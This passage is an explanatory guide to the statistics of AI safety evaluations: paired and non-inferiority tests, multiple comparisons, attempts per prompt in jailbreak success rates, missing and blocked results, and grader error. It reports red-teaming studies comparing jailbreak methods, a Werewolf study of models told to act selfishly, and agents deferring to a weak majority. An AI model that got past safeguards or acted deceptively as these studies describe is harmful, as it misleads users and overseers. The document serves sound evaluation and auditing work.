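Their test treats the two models' results as independent, but both models answered the same prompts. A paired test might change the conclusion on XSTest. By these counts, o1 wrongly refused 18 harmless prompts and Claude refused 28. If Claude also refused at least 13 of o1's 18, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.04 or lower. If the models shared no refusals, it is about 0.18. On StrongREJECT, the p-value is about 0.01 even if the models had no failures in common, so pairing can't overturn that result. However, the gap shrank to 2 points when humans did the grading. Publishing the results for each prompt would let readers run the paired test.

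A significant difference between two papers' results may also come entirely from how the tests were set up. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on one model with 100 prompts, varying only technical details such as the template that formats the conversation. Across settings that a careful researcher might choose, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A tester should therefore run both conditions with the same setup instead of comparing a new result with a published one.

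### Significant in one category but not in another

Suppose the reminder reduces failures on fraud prompts from 12/60 to 3/60 (Fisher's test, p = 0.025) and on self-harm prompts from 12/60 to 6/60 (p = 0.20). Neither test compares the two effects with each other, so it would be a mistake to report that the reminder works for fraud but not for self-harm.

The reductions are 15 and 10 points, a difference of 5 points. The squared standard error of this difference is the sum of r(1 − r)/60 over all four cells, which gives a standard error of 8.7 points. The difference is 0.6 standard errors (p = 0.57), so the data provide almost no evidence that the reminder works better for fraud.

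Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, gives an example in which one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, which is not significant. Gelman and Hal Stern developed the point in a 2006 article, and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the error of concluding that two effects differ because only one is significant as very common.

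*Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differed between males and females. In 111 of them, the researchers tested each sex separately and inferred a difference because the effect was significant in only one. Only 48 papers compared the effects directly and found a difference that supported the title. Safety papers that report which categories a safeguard "works" for risk the same mistake, particularly when the categories differ in size, because larger categories reach significance more easily.

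### Showing that a new version is no worse

Suppose an old model fails in 2 of 100 trials and a new one in 5 of 100. Newcombe's interval for the increase in failure rate runs from −2.8 to 9.3 percentage points, so the new model's rate could be 9 points higher. A developer might still report that the update did not affect safety, because Fisher's p-value is 0.44. Small tests nearly always give "no significant difference", so a dangerous update can easily pass one.

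Even a large difference can be nonsignificant when each condition has only 30 runs. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) had language models play the party game Werewolf, with 30 games per setting, and told one player to care only about its own survival. With Llama 3.3 70B, the village team won 67% of games when the player who could protect others was loyal and 40% when it was selfish, a difference of 27 points (p = 0.07, Fisher's test). Across all models and village roles, selfishness lowered the win rate by 13.75 points on average, although only a few of the individual comparisons were significant. The average is much better evidence than the individual tests because it pools results from four models and three village roles. Its standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

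To show that a new version is no worse, the developer needs a non-inferiority test. The developer first states a margin, the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate, and then shows that the one-sided 95% upper limit for the difference is below it. Newcombe's formula gives this limit if 1.645 replaces 1.96 in the Wilson intervals. An equivalence test also checks the other direction, by requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between minus the margin and plus the margin.

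With a margin of 2 points, the new model does not pass the test even if both models fail 2 of 100 trials, because the upper limit for the difference is 4.1 points. If both fail 12 of 600, the upper limit is 1.4 points and the new model passes. If both true rates are 2%, a test with this margin needs about 600 trials per model for an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 1 point, it needs about 2,400.

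The margin has to suit the old model's failure rate. If the old model fails once in 1,000 trials, a new one could fail almost 20 times as often and still be within 2 points, so a limit on the ratio makes more sense. Preferably, someone other than the developer should set the margin before the test. In a series of updates, each version also needs to be compared with the same reference model. If each may instead be 2 points worse than the one before it, five updates could add 10 points to the failure rate without any failing the test.

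### Many comparisons at once

If a tester compares two systems on 20 independent categories and the systems are equally safe on all of them, each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. If that chance is exactly 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm across the 20 tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Fisher's exact test is conservative in small cells, so the chance is lower there. With 20 trials per system in each category and true failure rates of 10%, it is about 21%.

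Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The analyst finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then reports that difference and all those with smaller p-values. This method's guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related.

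In an invented table of ten categories, the four largest p-values are 0.09, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. The other six are below 0.05:

| p-value | Holm's limit | Accepted by Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Accepted by Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | yes | 0.005 | yes |
| 0.004 | 0.0056 | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 0.008 | 0.0063 | no | 0.015 | yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0071 | no | 0.020 | yes |
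| 0.021 | 0.0083 | no | 0.025 | yes |
| 0.040 | 0.0100 | no | 0.030 | no |

Without correction, the analyst would report six differences. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves five and Holm leaves two.

A correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests count as one family, so the analyst should define the family in advance. Zhang and colleagues applied Holm's method separately to a primary and a secondary set of comparisons and claimed to control false alarms only for the primary set. In *PresenceBench*, Holm's correction across the safety comparisons raised the p-value for 6/72 against 1/72 from 0.116 to 0.579.

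Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix a poor measure. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of how often coding models recommend software packages that don't exist, compared every pair of models with Holm's correction over the 10 pairs and checked each result by randomly reshuffling the data. It also reports failure rates both per package mentioned and per answer. Reporting both is useful because the models refused or returned no code for 1.3% to 31.5% of requests, which lowers the rate per answer but not the rate per package. A model can therefore look safer on the per-answer rate simply because it answers less often.

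Holm's method suits a published claim that one system is safer than another in particular categories. It is poorly suited to choosing which categories to investigate, because it will miss real problems when there are many cells. Benjamini–Hochberg or even uncorrected p-values are better for that, provided that the tester then reruns the flagged categories on new prompts. If the first round flags 5 of 20 categories, Holm's correction for the second round covers only five comparisons, so its strictest threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.0025.

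## What to state beside the rate

Two systems that behave identically can have different measured failure rates if one test allowed more attempts per prompt, dropped more crashed runs or used a stricter grader. Significance tests can't detect this because they only help to rule out chance, and running more trials makes the false difference look more convincing. Readers can catch it only if the tester reports these details beside the rate.

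### Attempts per prompt

Some testers give a system several attempts at each prompt and count the prompt as failed if any attempt fails. If the attempts are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 98.1% |
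| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |

A system that fails on 0.5% of attempts would show a rate of 4.9% in a test with ten attempts per prompt. It would look worse than a system that fails on 1% of attempts and gets only one attempt per prompt.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two attack methods. The original paper reported attack success rates, as security testers usually call failure rates, of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and, in effect, succeeded if any of them was harmful, while the older method drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful response on each try would therefore count as a success 98% of the time for the new method and 1% of the time for the old one. The two rates don't show which method works better,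 and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest allowing both the same number of tries.

They also ran their own experiments, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings, which differed in how randomly the model chose its words. The single-response rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with randomness. Suppose, for example, that a model always complies with 2 of 10 harmful requests and never with the other 8. The share of requests that produce a harmful response is 20% whether each request gets one response or 49. If a more random setting gives every request a 20% chance of a harmful response, the single-response rate doesn't change, but all 10 requests will almost certainly produce a harmful response within 49 tries.

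A baseline comparison can also be unfair if the baseline gets fewer tries. A large study of 17 attack methods allowed each method about 50 tries per request, but gave the unaltered requests only one. For one model, the best method scored 88% and the baseline 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 tries, the baseline reached 83%. They used a different grader and a more random setting, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent advantage came from the extra tries.

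Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the test settings can reverse a ranking. One method led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 after the researchers limited both to five responses per request. They also changed how one of the methods searched, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

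A rate that counts any failure in k attempts can't be converted to a single-attempt rate without more data. If 30% of prompts failed at least once in 10 attempts, the share of attempts that failed could be as low as 3%, if each of those prompts failed once, or as high as 30%, if they failed every time. The tester should report both rates, or the number of failures for each prompt. The single-attempt rate is suited to estimating risk in ordinary use, while the any-failure rate is suited to estimating risk from a persistent attacker, provided that k is a realistic number of tries. The confidence interval for the any-failure rate depends on the number of prompts, not the total number of responses.

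#### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities the rates estimate be worth comparing. Comparing one attempt with 392 fails this condition, as would a drug trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its own quantity accurately.

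Checking either condition requires a precise definition of what the test estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to specify which responses count as harmful, which population of requests the prompts represent, what resources the attacker has, and how several attempts combine into one result. They reviewed the literature and found that definitions of the success rate were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. Readers usually can't correct a comparison of such rates without very detailed logs. A team that attacks a system only to find examples of unsafe behaviour doesn't need a rate, so these requirements don't apply to it.

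A poor choice of prompts can make the definition of a failure wrong. The study of 17 methods used 160 prompts that were supposed to violate providers' usage policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activity against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would be a clear violation for one, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. Many of the "failures" in that category may therefore have been ordinary helpful answers.

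### Missing results and the denominator

Some trials end without a result because the agent crashes, the answer is empty or the grader returns no usable label. Dropping these trials does not bias the failure rate if they would have failed as often as the rest, but it creates a false difference between two systems' rates if one system loses a larger share of its unsafe runs than the other.

In a hypothetical comparison, an old model deletes protected files in 40 of 400 trials, or 10%. A new model would also delete them in 40 of 400, but a software fault crashes 20 of those 40 runs first. The tester drops the crashed runs and reports 20 failures in 380 trials, or 5.3%. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the new model looks significantly safer, but its failure rate will rise to 10% once someone fixes the fault.

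The tester can bound the damage without knowing how the missing trials would have ended. In the best case they were all safe, and in the worst case they were all failures:

best case = failures / all trials = 20/400 = 5%

worst case = (failures + missing) / all trials = 40/400 = 10%

The worst-case rate equals the old model's rate, so the data don't show that the new model is safer. To allow for chance as well, the tester can take the lower exact limit for 20 in 400 and the upper exact limit for 40 in 400, which gives a 95% interval of 3.1% to 13.4%.

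*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that VibeThinker-3B, a small open model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of 1,200 harmful prompts, and that 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 140 in 1,200, or 11.7%. The paper rejects that reading because a missing answer is not a refusal. If all the missing answers had been unsafe, the rate would have been about 48%.

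Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a higher unsafe rate than VibeThinker, at 21.8%, but either model could be the safer one. At least 94% of Llama's answers were present, so its bounds are no wider than 20.5% to 26.5%, and VibeThinker's range of 11.7% to 48% includes all of these values. Readers can check this because the paper prints the coverage beside the rates.

A tester also has to state which part of the output the grader saw. The same paper also uses a measure that counts a trial as unsafe if either the visible reasoning or the final answer gives harmful help. When the researchers switched on the reasoning mode of four Qwen3 models, the unsafe rate rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points on final answers alone and by 5.2 to 13.4 points on the broader measure.

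#### Blocked and diverted answers

Safety filters add another kind of missing result. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with filters that stopped some prompts from reaching it. Depending on how a tester connected to the model, a blocked prompt produced a refusal or went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent evaluators scored such prompts on tests of ability:

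| Evaluator | Treatment of blocked prompts | Score for Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | The older model's answer counts as Fable 5's | 64.9 on its overall index, in first place |
| Vals AI, first version | The older model's answer counts as Fable 5's | 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a science test |
| Vals AI, second version | Every refusal counts as a wrong answer | 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
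| Agents' Last Exam | Separate score for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone | 22.8% alone, 22.0% on all tasks |

The rule change moved the model from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. It lowered the overall Vals score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. An overall exclusion rate can therefore look harmless even when one cell has lost almost half its trials.

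Counting blocked prompts as non-failures usually makes a system look safer. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful prompts and the model fails on 2 of the other 40. The deployed product has a failure rate of 2%. The model's rate is 5% on the prompts that reached it, and its rate on all 100 without the filter could be anything from 2% to 62%. Each figure is reasonable to report, but if two systems both had these counts, it would be a mistake to compare 2% for one with 5% for the other. The table should give the number of blocked prompts for every cell and state whether the rate describes the model or the product.

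### Errors by the grader

Let α be the true failure rate. The grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe trials that it wrongly flags. On average, a test will then show

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When failures are rare, nearly all trials are safe, so the second term can dominate. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and the grader catches 90% of real failures. With an FPR of 2%, the observed rate is 0.45% + 1.99%, or 2.4%, and fewer than one in five flagged trials is a real failure. If an update to the grader cuts the FPR to 1%, the observed rate falls to 1.4%. With 5,000 trials before and after the update, a significance test would give a p-value below 0.001 for this drop, even though the system hasn't changed.

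The exact interval does not account for the grader's errors, because it describes the rate at which the grader flags trials. For 122 flags in 5,000 trials, the interval runs from about 2.0% to 2.9%, well above the true failure rate of 0.5%.

Allowing several attempts per prompt makes false positives more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 safe responses to a prompt 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 50 harmful requests and used one selected response to decide whether each request counted as a failure. A grader that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases marked all 50 requests as failures, while a language model with written scoring instructions marked half.

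#### How far graders disagree

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) changed the grader while keeping the attacks and responses fixed. They ran 25 categories of attack from Garak, an open-source security scanner, on three models, producing about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. Garak's own graders, which mostly apply fixed rules, disagreed with a language-model grader on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. The choice of grader could change the reported attack success rates by as much as ±33%.

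Disagreement between the two graders ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. Random errors don't explain 97%, since a grader that tossed a coin would disagree only half the time. The two graders were probably applying nearly opposite definitions of success in that category. Replacing the graders in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. Erez and colleagues measured accuracy against labels from a third model, which they checked against human annotations.

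Nguyen and colleagues used three graders to score the same 150 cases of one attack method, and the graders counted 144, 94 and 4 successes. The highest count came from a grader that searched for refusal phrases. When the researchers read 50 of the responses, they found that 31 only restated the request in English, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help. For another method, the grader that had counted 94 successes found none, while the one that had counted 4 found 56. Neither of these two graders is consistently stricter, so no single conversion factor can make their results comparable.

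*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model and checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Both recommendations are sound, but a shared grader can still make different errors on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true failure rate of 50% and the grader correctly labels 80% of the responses from each, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses from the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% from the second.

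They also cite a real case in which two graders often misclassified a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as compliance, an error that was rare with other models. They therefore recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

#### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

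corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In a hypothetical test, a grader flags 24 of 1,000 trials, or 2.4%. To measure its errors, people label other responses from the same system. The grader catches 45 of 50 real failures (90%) and wrongly flags 4 of 200 safe trials (2%). The corrected rate is (2.4% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or about 0.45%.

The error rates are estimates too, and leaving out their uncertainty makes the corrected rate look far more precise than it is. If q is the observed rate in n trials, a is the corrected rate, and people labelled n₁ failures and n₀ safe trials, the standard error is approximately

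√( q(1 − q)/n + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the standard error is 1.25 percentage points. Treating the error rates as known would reduce it to 0.55 points. Uncertainty in the FPR accounts for about four fifths of the variance because the FPR was estimated from only 200 safe trials. Even a million more test trials would therefore leave the standard error above 1.1 points.

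A normal-approximation interval would extend below zero here. The exact 95% interval for 4 in 200 is 0.55% to 5.0%. Correcting the lower limit gives a true rate of 2.1%, and correcting the upper limit gives a negative number, which means a rate of zero. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the 2.4%. Whenever the observed rate is close to the FPR, the test can't distinguish a system with rare failures from one with none.

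When failures are rare, it often takes less work to have people check every flag. Suppose they find that 4 of the 24 flags are real, then read a random 200 of the 976 unflagged trials and find no failures. The one-sided 95% upper limit for missed failures is 1.5% of the unflagged trials, or about 15. The 1,000 trials therefore contain at least 4 real failures and, with 95% confidence, at most about 19. The FPR no longer matters, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unread trials.

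Estimating the TPR is harder because real failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, a representative sample of 1,000 trials contains about five. The tester can write artificial failures or borrow them from a less safe system, but these may be easier to recognise, which would make the grader look better than it is. The tester should state in the table where the labelled failures came from.

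### What papers and developers print

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This share includes papers that gave only an error bar, though people sometimes quote it as the share that used statistical tests. The figure is approximate because reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately across the questions. It covers benchmarks of every kind and predates the 2026 papers that report Wilson intervals and paired tests.

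Error bars have become more common in developers' announcements, but many are hard to interpret. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that most he saw showed one standard error on either side of the score. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. For 10 failures in 100 trials, it would run from 7% to 13%, while the exact 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. Scale AI printed a plus-or-minus figure without defining it. Anthropic mentioned resampling within problems in its label but didn't state whether the bar was a standard error or an interval. METR, a non-profit evaluator, was the only organisation he found that used labelled 95% intervals. He collected his examples informally, and they mostly concern ability, so they don't establish how often safety tables have the same fault.

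Official guidance is still tentative. In January 2026, NIST announced draft voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark was meant to measure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's suggestion to consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to also report the variation between runs and to treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for safety evaluation.

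The international guidance was still citing the draft in July 2026. Neither document is written mainly for safety rates. The draft focuses on measuring capabilities, and the international guidance excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a statement that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. That is a good caution, and an upper limit on the failure rate for each test with no observed failures would quantify part of it. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sentence reporting these rates gives neither the number of requests nor an interval.

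In its summary of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says, without giving figures, that the model had fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 on a new elections test. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). Readers need the number of attempts to weigh either statement.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a better example in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*. They tested whether an agent in charge of others follows a poorly argued majority, and reported a rate of 0.48 (457 of 944) with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.54 that allows for repeated use of the same cases. They also reported that 6,615 of 6,632 outputs in that part of the study contained a valid decision, so missing results could have had little effect on the rate.

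Xie and colleagues also report the share of cited witness claims that lost their stated limitations. This rate needs more care because it leaves out claims that the agent never cited. An agent that cites fewer claims has a smaller denominator, and the claims in it may be easier to cite with their limitations intact. The paper states the denominator, so readers can see the problem.

### A model table row

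An invented row for one cell might look like this:

| Condition | Category | Failures / scored trials | Failure rate | Exact 95% interval | Rate if missing trials were all safe / all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, no safety reminder | Fraud | 6/120 | 5.0% | 1.9% to 10.6% | 4.8% / 8.8% |

The remaining facts fit in a note under the table, since they usually apply to many rows:

> We removed 6 near-copies before the test, then ran each of the 125 distinct prompts once. Three runs crashed and two produced no answer; the rate excludes them. A failure is a response that gives usable help with the fraud. People graded all 120 responses. The automatic grader, which we used only for comparison, caught 5 of the 6 failures and wrongly flagged 3 of the 114 safe responses. We fixed the prompts, the number of trials and the interval method in advance. The interval applies to similar prompts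 under the same settings. The data file gives the result for every prompt.

If the tester ran each prompt several times, the row also needs the number of runs and an interval that allows for clustering. A row that reports an overall rate needs the weights used to combine the cells.

### Auditing somebody else's table

When a table gives a percentage and the number of trials, an auditor can multiply them and round to a whole number to recover the count of failures, then use the exact formula to get the interval. A rate of 8.5% in 1,000 trials means 85 failures and an interval of 6.8% to 10.4%. In large tests, several counts can round to the same percentage. For example, 0.4% of 5,000 trials could be anything from 18 to 22 failures, so the auditor should take the lower limit for 18 and the upper limit for 22.

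A percentage reported without the number of trials still implies a minimum for that number. If each request counted once, OpenAI's figure of 91.5% requires at least 47 requests, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to it. If both models faced the same requests, the minimum is 59, with Astra failing to refuse 5 and the older model failing to refuse 24. Even with so few requests, Astra's advantage would be clear (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.001), but its own rate would be quite uncertain, because the exact interval for 5 in 59 is 2.8% to 18.7%. These calculations don't apply if the percentage is an average over several tests.

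A percentage that doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers may be an average over several runs. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the score of 55.56% for Claude Fable 5 corresponds to 110 correct answers. The other score, 93.18%, would need 184.5 correct answers, so it can't come from a single run with one point per question. It probably averages two or more runs.

An unlabelled error bar leaves the sample size ambiguous. If a table gives 9% ± 4 points and the bar is a 95% normal-approximation interval, the test had about 197 independent trials (1.96² × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.04²). If the bar is one standard error, the test had about 51. An auditor who knows the actual number of trials can often tell which kind of bar it is. The same calculation also reveals clustering, as with 457 in 944, for which Xie and colleagues give an interval as wide as one from roughly 300 independent trials.

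Totals should also agree with their parts. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those the older model helped answer. According to the article, about 35% of tasks were refused. That share would make the overall rate 21.0%, but the published figure is 22.0%, which implies a share of about 15%. The published figures probably use different denominators or weights.

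An auditor can work through the rest of a table in this order:

| Check | What to calculate or ask | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Is a failure one bad attempt, or any bad attempt in k? | k differs between conditions, or the interval counts responses instead of prompts |
| Distinct prompts | How many remain after removing copies? | The interval treats copies or repeated runs as independent |
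| Missing trials | Subtract scored trials from planned ones in each cell, then compute the best and worst cases | The bounds reverse the ranking |
| Blocked prompts | Does the rate describe the model or the product? | One condition counts a blocked prompt as safe and the other drops it |
| Grader | Compare the observed rate with the FPR for the same system | The two are close, or the grader changed between conditions |
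| Interval | Recompute it from the count | The table has bars without a type and level, or a zero without an upper limit |
| Overall rate | Recompute it with the same weights for every system | The order of the systems changes |
| Planning | Who fixed the number of trials, the exclusions and the categories, and when? | The tester chose any of them after seeing results |
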